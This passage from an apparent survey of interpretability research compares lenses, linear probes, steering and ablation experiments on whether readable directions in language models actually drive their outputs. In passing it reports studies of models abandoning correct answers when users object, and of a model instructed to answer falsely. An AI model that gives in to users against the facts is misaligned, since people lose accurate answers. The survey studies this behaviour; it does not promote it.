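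Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the activation's component in that subspace with the corresponding component from another, randomly chosen input. They did this one token at a time and averaged the alignments. Alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. The rise with depth is unsurprising, because fewer layers remain in which the model's computation can differ from the lens's. Comparing the lenses at the same layer is more informative, although each lens was tested on its own ten directions rather than a shared set.

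Because the directions come from the lens, this design can show that the model responds to what the lens relies on, but it is poorly suited to finding what the lens misses. A simpler version, for an ordinary probe with a single score, correlates the change in the score with the change in the logit difference across inputs.

### A lens made from the model's own layers

Li and Janson used the same two tests to compare the tuned lens with their own Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens. The OCA lens keeps the rest of the model but replaces the output of every later attention layer at the last token with a constant chosen by optimal ablation. This stops any further information from reaching the last token from earlier ones, while the later MLPs still process what is already there. In GPT-2 XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, a level the tuned lens did not reach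 at any layer.

A lens might respond to an intervention when the model does not. Suppose an early activation contains a hint that usually accompanies "Paris", and a later attention layer copies "Paris" from another token. A tuned lens can learn to predict "Paris" from the hint. Removing the hint then changes the lens's prediction, but the model's answer stays the same because attention still copies "Paris" from the other token.

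Li and Janson scored both lenses on two measures, each ranging from −1 to 1. Magnitude correlation compares how much different interventions change the lens and the model on average, and direction similarity is the alignment formula above. Each intervention set the activation's component along one direction to its mean. They found the original search for directions computationally demanding and unstable, so for a linear lens with matrix W and activations with covariance Σ, they instead split the product WΣ^½ into perpendicular directions ranked by strength (a singular value decomposition). Multiplying by Σ^½ accounts for how much activations vary, so a direction ranks high only if ordinary variation along it changes the lens's output.

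The OCA lens scored significantly better than the tuned lens on both measures at every layer, and other kinds of intervention gave similar results. This is partly because the lens contains the model's own MLPs and therefore shares much of the model's response to any change. The result supports using the OCA lens to read predictions, but it doesn't show that a linear probe trained on labels would respond like the model.

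### Intervention success and coherence

A researcher can also use a probe or lens to insert a concept and check whether the model's text changes accordingly. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, built a common framework for this. An encoder turns an activation into readable features, the researcher edits one feature, and a decoder turns the result back into an activation. Sparse autoencoders come with a decoder. For the logit and tuned lenses, Bhalla and colleagues constructed an approximate inverse of the map from activations to tokens. For probes, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation.

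The experimenters tested ten topics, including coffee, chess, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". The models were GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Intervention success is the share of outputs that mention the topic. Llama 3.1 8B rated the coherence of each output, based on its grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. These ratings correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.94. To compare methods fairly, the experimenters also measured the length of each edit relative to the activation.

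The probes had 100% accuracy on both training and test data for every topic and model, but they needed much larger edits than the lenses to make the model bring up the topic. The logit lens reached a success rate of about 0.5 and the tuned lens about 0.6 while coherence stayed within one point of the unedited average. Probes, autoencoders and steering vectors (differences between class means) all had a worse trade-off between success and coherence. When the edits were too strong, every method produced repetitive text, but only the lenses produced text that repeated words related to the topic. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any edit.

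Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the probes had learned spurious correlations in their 200 pairs of training sentences. They also found that the lenses' edits were nearly perpendicular to those of the probes and autoencoders, even when both sets of edits succeeded. One possible reason is that a probe detects a topic in text the model has already read, whereas a lens looks for words the model may produce next.

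The test favours the lenses, though, because an output counts as a success if it contains a particular word, and the logit lens edits the direction that raises that word's logit. No method did consistently well on religion, gendered language and French, and the logit lens could not represent French. The test shows only whether a direction is sufficient to produce a topic, not whether the model uses that direction when the topic comes up by itself.

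Coherence matters because a broken model can still score well. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between instructions, one edit raised the main behavioural score from 0.132 to 0.276, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops.

### Why a good reading direction may not change behaviour

If w is the probe's direction and u is the direction of a linear readout, adding αw to the activation changes the readout by α(u·w). We can't infer u·w from the probe's accuracy. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two classes perfectly, but later layers may respond to only a few of them.

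In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly, and so did the difference between the class means. They expected that adding the class-mean direction would make the model refuse to answer about invented places, but it refused less often. In terms of the four pairs, this resembles (2, −2).

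Another direction, built from the output-matrix rows of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", also separated real from invented places almost perfectly, but its cosine with the class-mean direction was only 0.11. Adding it cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. The two directions were equally good at telling real places from invented ones, so their accuracy could not have predicted that adding them would have different effects.

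This is partly because another signal dominates the output. Near the end of the network, a logit-lens reading of the Norlandia prompt assigns about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The rest of the activation is typically 12 times as large as the component along the detection direction, and removing that component hardly changes the reading. The component is still easy to detect because it differs consistently between real and invented places.

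Galeone and colleagues found that such failures can't be predicted from the angle between the reading direction and a direction known to change behaviour. The cautious-word direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a direction for refusal, which seems to explain why it had only a partial effect. However, when they studied whether the model wraps its answers in code formatting, which is easy to control, the class-mean direction was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that controlled it. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low cosine for invented places (0.20) but refused to answer about all of them.

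The choice of reading direction can greatly affect how much adding it changes the model's behaviour. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, the class-mean direction gave the strongest separation at layer 12, but adding it raised the behavioural score only from 0.132 to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised the score to 0.530. A single probe trained on all four kinds did less well, because the kinds with the largest differences in activation dominated its weights.

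### Predicting an effect from downstream connections

If later layers determine whether a direction has an effect, it may help to look at which later features the direction feeds. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tried this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), using features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Two features were active on the word "green" and looked alike when described in the usual way, by the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote directly. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

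The two features had different effects because they fed different later features. The one that mattered on the first question fed features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other fed features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the experimenters asked for the hex code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The second feature would have produced a pair like (3, 0.1) on the first question, but it had a large effect on the hex question. If an alignment test finds that a model doesn't use a direction, that finding covers only the kinds of prompt in the test.

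The next test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
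|---|---|
| Most activating texts | 0.457 |
| Texts and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than directly promoted tokens, but the best score was still closer to chance than to perfect. With only ten groups, the differences may be partly luck, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. A real search would be harder, because several of the features might have an effect, or none. The method should apply to any direction in the residual stream, including a probe's. It can suggest which of several similar probes to ablate first, and on what kind of prompt, but it can't replace the ablation.

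### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build a lens from the effects of activations, so that it doesn't have to learn to predict the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each entry of the final activation would change if each entry of an earlier activation changed slightly. At each layer, they average the Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones:

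J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Each row of WJ is a readout direction for one token, averaged over many contexts. It corresponds to u in the linear example. Averaging keeps the directions that generally make the model more likely to produce a token, now or later, and leaves out effects specific to one prompt.

To test the directions, Gurnee and colleagues swap concepts. They put the directions for two words side by side in a matrix V, read the activation's two coordinates as c = V⁺h (V⁺ is the pseudoinverse), exchange them to get c′, and write them back:

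h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

If "spider" has a coordinate of 5 and "ant" a coordinate of 1, the swap gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 5 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The model never writes "spider", but it has to identify the animal before it can give the number of legs.

This evidence is more specific than a drop in accuracy, because a damaged model would rarely give the right number of legs for an ant by chance. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might already have contained some of the answer "6", so the experimenters also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the network's depth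 earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model computes the answer from the concept.

They then applied the test to ordinary probes. For each unspoken concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all concepts. They split this direction into a part that 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reconstruct, usually 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the small part produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not restore the concept there. Most of what this probe measures therefore has little effect on these answers, but a small part of it has a large effect.

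The comparison with other lenses shows that predicting a model's output differs from finding the directions the model uses. The tuned lens matched the model's next-token distribution best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens matched it worst. But on these two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating the corresponding direction from either other lens. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer early, without the intermediate steps. Similarly, a probe that agrees with the model's answer may be detecting early signs of that answer rather than the concept that leads to it.

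The same reading can also have different effects in different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in an unnamed language and swapped, for example, "Spanish" for "French". When they asked the model to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, the answer matched the swapped-in language in nearly every trial. When they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in both kinds of task, so the reading alone could not show which task depended on it.

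A successful swap shows that the direction can redirect the model's answer. A failed swap is hard to interpret because each direction corresponds to a single token, and the model may represent a concept in a way that no single token captures. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

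*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, accepts the main claims and explains why the lenses differ. Regression, which resembles the tuned lens's training, finds whatever tends to appear at the final layer when a given activation occurs earlier, including ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny increase in one concept, without those further associations. The review also warns that noise in a direction matters more for interventions than for reading. Ablating along a noisy direction removes only part of the concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also amplifies the error.

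The reviewer's team reproduced some of the results in Qwen 3.6 27B, but their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental error or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If so, a swap can succeed even if the model doesn't compute one from the other.

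A forum post, *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after refitting on 150 sequences. Gurnee and colleagues also found it worse at predicting the output, so the low ranking doesn't show whether its directions affect GPT-2's answers. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about using the lens on small models, since their study covered only much larger ones.

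## What experiments find when readable directions are ablated

### Balanced brackets

In most tasks, nobody knows exactly what information a language model needs, so an ablation with no effect is hard to judge. Sharma and colleagues chose a task where the needed information is known, which is closing nested brackets. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, so after "([{" the only valid closing bracket is "}". The model therefore needs the type of the last open bracket. The depth (3 here) doesn't determine that type, and the distance between brackets in the nesting tree could at most help the model find the right bracket.

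Their basic models had two layers with one attention head each and were trained on 10,000 strings with 20 types of bracket. When two matching brackets were at least ten positions apart, the models chose the right closing bracket 98.2% to 100% of the time. Depth was fairly readable from the residual stream after the second layer, where a probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true values. Distance was less readable. The distance probe reached a correlation of only 0.35, and its squared error was larger than if it had always guessed the average distance.

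Ablating depth didn't lower accuracy in the harder versions of the task. For distance, the experimenters removed between 2 and 32 of the probe's directions from a model with 64 dimensions, and compared the change in accuracy with the change from removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed | Distance probe | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
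| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

A single attention link mattered far more. Where a bracket closes, the second layer's head put about 98% of its weight on the matching open bracket, compared with less than 2% if it had spread its weight evenly. Sharma and colleagues removed this link by setting its attention score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. This lowered accuracy in the harder versions by 0.967, while removing a random link lowered it by 0.014.

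They also found that the model retrieves the bracket type in the second layer's attention. They changed the type of an open bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing one, then copied activations at the closing position from the unchanged run into the changed run. Copying them before the second layer's attention corrected none of the errors, and copying them afterwards corrected all of them. Only the first result is informative, because the rest of the computation depends only on the copied activation, which guarantees the second.

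Removing a few random directions from a large model usually does almost nothing, but here removing two lowered accuracy by a fifth. These models have to distinguish 42 tokens with 64 dimensions, so they probably have little unused space. Removing the probe's leading directions therefore does unusually little harm, which is stronger evidence than if it had done as much harm as removing random ones. But this holds only at low rank. The distance probe reads 32 dimensions, and removing that many lowered accuracy by 0.458, nearly half of the model's accuracy. The effect at ranks 16 and 32 also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.45.

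An attention head multiplies the residual stream by one matrix to get a query for the current token and by another to get a key for each earlier token. The match between query and key sets the attention weight. Sharma and colleagues passed the probe's directions through the same matrices and removed the results from the queries and keys. The attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.778 with 8 directions, 0.816 with 16 and 0.890 with 32, leaving almost none. Removing the results from only the queries or only the keys also reduced the weight strongly.

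These figures are changes in attention weight, not in accuracy, and the study doesn't compare them with results for random subspaces. Ablating random subspaces did a lot of damage in the residual stream, so it might have done so here too. Sharma and colleagues still conclude that the attention head probably uses the geometry their probes found.

The two tests may disagree because of where the ablation is applied. The probes read the stream after the second layer, when attention has already retrieved the bracket type. If the ablation also acts there, as the description of the method suggests, it comes too late to affect attention. The head could then use distance to find the right bracket, and the distance information could remain in the stream without being used again. The model may also use depth in ways the accuracy measure doesn't detect. Depth determines when a string can end and when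 a bracket has to close, but accuracy is measured only by whether the model picks the right type for distant pairs.

The study repeats part of the work on simple English sentences, where a model must match a verb to its subject despite up to three distracting phrases. In three of four training runs, removing the attention link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, chance level. The fourth model also used attention in its first layer and failed only when the link was removed in both layers. These results support the finding about attention. A probe read the subject's number with at least 99% accuracy, but the study reports no ablation of that probe's direction, so the finding about probe directions remains untested in English.

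### Which features of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe direction may combine parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. Tiwari and colleagues separated them with a sparse autoencoder, which writes an activation as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by the feature's activity fᵢ. The probe's score is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ)

A feature contributes a lot to this score only if it is active and its direction is close to the probe's. Ranking features by w·dᵢ alone ignores how active they are.

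Experimenters instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements. A probe at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. The experimenters then ablated sets of 16 features, chosen in different ways, and recorded the share of answers that flipped and the relative change in the probe's score.

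| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the probe direction and active | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Close to the probe direction, and the output is sensitive to them | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Close to the probe direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| The output is sensitive to them | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Ablating the features closest to the probe direction changed the probe's score more than three times as much as ablating the features in the second row, but flipped only half as many answers. Ablating the closest features also removed more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the others), so the size of the edit doesn't explain why it flipped fewer answers.

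Removing features that move the probe's score can also change the model's answers. Removing the set in the top row changed the score most and flipped the most answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. That set shares only three features with the set chosen by closeness to the probe. A feature's angle to the probe is a poor guide without checking whether the feature is active. The output's sensitivity to a feature is also a poor guide by itself, because it measures the effect of a tiny change, and ablating a barely active feature removes little.

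As the experimenters ablated more of the features that ranked high on both closeness and sensitivity, the share of answers that flipped rose to 31% at 96 features, then unexpectedly fell to 10% at 126. The lowest-ranked of these features pushed the answer in the opposite direction and cancelled part of the effect. The effect also varied by topic. At 16 features, ablation flipped 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations and none about classes of animals, possibly because the model favored one answer too strongly on the animal questions.

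These comparisons are unusually informative because they use the same model, statements and layer. But they cover only one model and one autoencoder, and the control for the whole probe direction was a set of random features rather than a random direction of matched variance.

### Tracing the probe and the output separately

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* finds a sharper separation by starting from the circuits behind each output. It replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders, whose features are easier to interpret. For each prompt, it then lists the features that contributed to the next token's logit, which researchers usually trace, and those that contributed to a probe's score. It ablates the features found only in the probe's list, only in the logit's list, or in both, and counts how often the most probable next token changes.

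| Model and concept | Probe only | Output only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | 0% | 92% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 25% | 100% | 67% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0% | 100% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sentiment | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0% | 100% | 17% |

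The effects on the probe were reversed. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3, while removing the output-only features lowered it only to 101.8.

The near-perfect flip rates in the "output only" column partly result from how the tracing selects features. It keeps those that together account for 80% of the effect on the chosen logit, so removing a large share of them should change the token. In Gemma, the output-only sets were also 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because for toxicity in Llama the probe-only set was larger (about 244 features against 203) and still changed no tokens. The study reports no results from ablating random sets of features. The zero flip rates partly make up for this, since they show that ablating a couple of hundred features doesn't always change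 the output.

Those zeros are also weaker evidence about the model's use of a concept than they seem. In one of the paper's examples, a harassment report quotes a toxic remark and the model predicts the word "removed". If ablation leaves that word unchanged, the word didn't depend on the features behind the probe's score, but the model might still use them later in its response, or when a user asks whether the remark is offensive. Ablating probe-only features changed tokens only for truthfulness in Gemma, where the concept may have more bearing on the next word. The zero for truthfulness in Llama is uninformative, because that probe was only 55.2% accurate and its list had about 11 probe-only features.

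### Reading and steering during training

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested whether a readable direction comes to influence the output as a model learns. The study used four families of short-answer tasks and six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training from step 1,000 to step 143,000. For each combination of model, training step and task family, Xun trained a probe, added its unit direction to the residual stream at the same site, and measured the change in the right answer's logit lead over its closest rival.

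This experiment steers with the reading direction instead of ablating it, so it tests whether the direction can change the model's answer but doesn't test whether the model needs the information along it.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size, from the first checkpoint onwards, but steering had almost no effect. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, its effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions of the same length. Four of the other five effects were negative, all in the first 2,000 steps, so steering towards the right answer made it less likely. The only positive effect was in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 tests would fall outside the range by chance, so five isn't many more than expected from noise.

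The null results at the start of training are also the least surprising, because the 12-billion-parameter model could hardly do the tasks then. Its logits separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.524, compared with 0.909 at the end of training, and a direction can't control an answer that the model hasn't learned to give. If a probe can read a variable almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, the variable may also be closely tied to surface features of the prompt. A probe on the untrained network would have tested this, but the study's earliest checkpoint is step 1,000.

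The late checkpoints provide stronger evidence. By the end of training, activations in the largest model typically extended 2.16 units along the probe direction, 57 times as far as at step 1,000. Adding one unit changed the answer's lead by about 0.002 logits. If the model's response were linear, removing the whole component would change the lead by about 0.005 logits. Xun did not run the ablation, but this extrapolation suggests that ablating this direction at this site would also have little effect.

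The smallest effect the experiment could detect depended on the model. The largest effect in any model was 0.016 logits, while random directions typically caused changes of 0.029 and 0.033 logits in the two largest models. Any effects in those two models were therefore too small to detect, though they may not be zero. Xun tried several strengths and the response stayed flat. Repeating the study on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

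### A hierarchy subspace that models need

*H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports more positive results for the same two concepts, depth and distance. Some of the researchers also worked on the bracket study. The team showed six models from the Qwen family a small binary tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another. Three were reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and three were older chat models.

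The experimenters reduced the activations to the ten directions of greatest variance, then fitted a five-dimensional probe for distance and a single direction for depth. They removed the resulting six-dimensional subspace at one layer while the model regenerated its response. They tested only questions that the model had originally answered correctly.

In the largest reasoning model, ablating the hierarchy subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the six directions of greatest variance in the reasoning text. Removing the six directions of greatest variance at the tree's nodes did somewhat more damage. These controls are appropriate because the probe was confined to ten high-variance directions, so ablating its subspace should easily do more damage than ablating a random one. The results show that the hierarchy subspace matters, but not clearly more than other high-variance directions.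 Ablating it affected the logits more than ablating the reasoning-text directions did, but not more than ablating the node directions.

Dawes and colleagues then turned to grade-school maths problems. A separate language model marked which steps of each solution depended on which earlier ones, and the probes predicted depth and distance in the resulting graph. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, again on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

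| Subspace removed | Reasoning model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 6.23 |
| Depth | 3.02 | 18.36 |
| Distance | 5.49 | 33.77 |
| Depth and distance | 4.40 | 39.02 |

The reasoning model had solved 91% of 400 problems, so 5.49 points is about 20 problems and 2.75 points is about 10. Removing both subspaces also caused fewer lost answers than removing distance alone, which suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. The chat model's result is much stronger, with about 103 lost answers against 19 for the random subspace. Dawes and colleagues think this is because the chat model's computation is more fragile and more concentrated in one place, not because it represents hierarchy better.

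In a third test, the reasoning model had to find the common ancestor of two nodes in a tree, and got 33 of 82 questions right. After the hierarchy ablation, 17 of those 33 answers were still right, compared with 24 after a random ablation. But the hierarchy ablation also corrected 16 answers that had been wrong, so total accuracy stayed at 33 of 82.

### Directions fitted to the model's own behaviour

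Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a right answer because the user objects. For each question, they subtracted the average activation before the model held firm from the average before it gave in, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing activations within a question prevents the direction from just separating easy questions from hard ones. They tested the direction on held-out questions and decided in advance that it needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and had to beat shuffled labels.

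The three models with more than 3 billion parameters passed, and the five smaller ones did not. The experimenters ablated the direction at every layer in two of the models that passed, and in one smaller model as a control.

| Model | AUROC | Answers flipped before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
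| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only ablating the direction with the best validation had a clear effect, reducing the number of flips by about 27%. The model didn't withdraw its answers more often, so it was keeping them rather than avoiding the question. The direction in the smallest model had comfortably beaten shuffled labels, but ablating it had no clear effect, which shows that statistical significance alone doesn't guarantee one.

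Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. The intervals only partly support this, since they are consistent with equal effects in the two Qwen models. The effects in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B differ by 6.2 points, about two and a half standard errors. But these models come from different families, and the Llama model fell into repetition loops in 13% of responses, with or without the ablation. The study also didn't ablate a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself, so removing some other direction at every layer might also have reduced flips.

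*From Behavior to Mechanism* compares removing its fitted direction with removing a random one. Removing the fitted direction at every layer more than halved the number of derailed responses in both splits of the data. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 of 50 responses derailed in the two splits, compared with 21 and 23 without ablation. The random ablation did change the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses, so it affected the model but barely changed how often responses derailed. This is good evidence that the result is specific to the fitted direction, at least for the small set of prompts tested.

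### Probe quality, task or type of intervention

Better probes don't consistently have larger ablation effects. Besides probes for depth and distance, Sharma and colleagues trained one to read the type of the last open bracket, and it was 100% accurate. The models need that information, but ablating the probe's direction had a much smaller effect than removing the attention link. In the maths experiment of Dawes and colleagues, the distance probe was slightly worse in the chat model (correlation 0.26) than in the reasoning model (0.29), yet removing its subspace reduced accuracy six times as much in the chat model. When Dawes and colleagues let their probes for the tree task use 50 high-variance directions instead of 10, the probes improved but the effect of ablation on the logits dropped sharply.

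Probe quality still matters at the low end, because a badly estimated direction may miss what the model uses. In a medical question-answering study, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), for example, removing three fitted directions out of 4,096 dimensions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to fit them, but by only 0.2 points on new data. Steering along those directions didn't reliably change the model's answers. The test of whether probe quality predicts an effect could also easily be extended. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that ablating the direction in Qwen2.5-14B, which had an AUROC of 0.720, will do nothing, but they postponed that run to stay within their budget.

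The task explains some of the differences in results. In the truth experiment, the model's answer judges whether the statement is true, so a truth direction has an obvious way to affect it. In the circuit-tracing study, the next word may have nothing to do with toxicity or sentiment. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted their direction to the model's behaviour, whereas the bracket probes predict facts about the input that the model may not need. But fitting a direction to behaviour doesn't always work, as the Llama result shows.

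The evidence is most direct for the type of intervention, because some studies varied it while keeping the model and task the same. Intervening on the bracket probes' directions had little effect in the residual stream but a large effect in the queries and keys. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found a similar contrast for a truth direction fitted on mixed data. Adding this direction had a weak or inconsistent effect on the model's answers, even when the added vector was about 1.35 times as long as a typical activation. Adding another truth direction, fitted under a single condition, shifted the answers at comparable strengths, and replacing the entire activation flipped all of them. Because that replacement also changes everything else in the activation, it can't show how many dimensions are responsible for the effect.

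A weakness of many of these ablations is that removing one direction can leave the concept readable in the rest of the activation. Jiang argues that in such cases the size of the drop doesn't show whether the model needed the concept.

Less forceful interventions have also produced positive results. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 18.1% of answers by ablating at a single layer, while *From Behavior to Mechanism* and Aamir and Bin Adil removed their directions at every layer. To separate the three explanations, an experiment would need to compare several probes of different accuracy for one concept in one model, apply the same interventions to each, and include some tasks that require the concept and some that don't.

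## When the information survives the ablation

Removing a probe's direction stops that probe from detecting the concept, but the rest of the activation may still encode it. The model can then keep using the concept, and the ablation has little effect even though the model's output depends on the concept.

### A label stored twice

Jiang illustrates the problem with an activation that has two entries, both equal to a label y:

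h = (y, y)

Suppose y is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the trained probe happens to read only the first entry, so w = (1, 0). Removing this direction gives

h′ = (0, y)

The original probe now gives the same output for every statement. But a new probe, trained on the ablated activations, can predict y from the second entry without error. The effect on the model's answers depends on which entry the later layers use.

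| Entry the model uses | Original probe | New probe | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Fails | Perfect | Falls to chance |
| Second | Fails | Perfect | Unchanged |

In the second row, the model uses the concept for every answer, but a researcher would conclude that it doesn't. In the first row, she might conclude that the model can't do the task without the concept, even though the concept was still available and the experiment never tested what the model does without it. The drop shows that the model uses the probe's direction, which is enough to rate the probe, but not that the model needs the concept.

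A refit check trains a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, the ablation has not removed the concept. Jiang ran this check on small models with four layers and 128 dimensions, in five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. He trained each design on parity, bracket depth, and tracking the order of three objects as the input shuffles them (permutation composition). In all three tasks, the model must output the current value at every token.

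In the first layer of the bracket transformer, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting. In the last layer of the parity Mamba, it was 0.987 before and 0.988 after. Across all designs, tasks and training runs, 58 of 60 refitted probes came within 0.02 of the original score. Accuracy also recovered after refitting when Jiang removed every direction the probe read instead of just one. On bracket depth, ablating one direction reduced the models' accuracy by close to a third, but the refitted probe was as accurate as the original, as in the first row of the table.

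### Removing directions until no probe works

If one ablation leaves the concept readable, a researcher can repeat it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Remove the direction it reads from every activation, or all its directions if the concept has more than two classes.
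3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine all the removed directions into one subspace, and ablate that.

Step 2 moves every activation into the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors in which the classifier detects nothing. Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the researcher can combine them without subtracting anything twice.

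On h = (y, y), INLP first deletes one entry, then the other, and stops because nothing is left. Removing the class-mean direction, (1, 1), would delete both entries at once. The number of directions INLP removes therefore depends partly on how efficiently the classifiers' directions capture the concept, so it doesn't show how many copies of the concept the model holds.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors. A linear classifier could tell male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after 35 rounds. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared these 35 rounds with removing only the direction between the class means. The single removal prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well, and it changed less of the rest of the space, such as which words were nearest neighbours.

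### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to erase a property from a model's activations, then measured how the model's predictions changed. Their model was BERT, which predicts words from the text on both sides. They erased six grammatical properties from its final layer, one at a time, and compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

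The table shows the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Without any ablation, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
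| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

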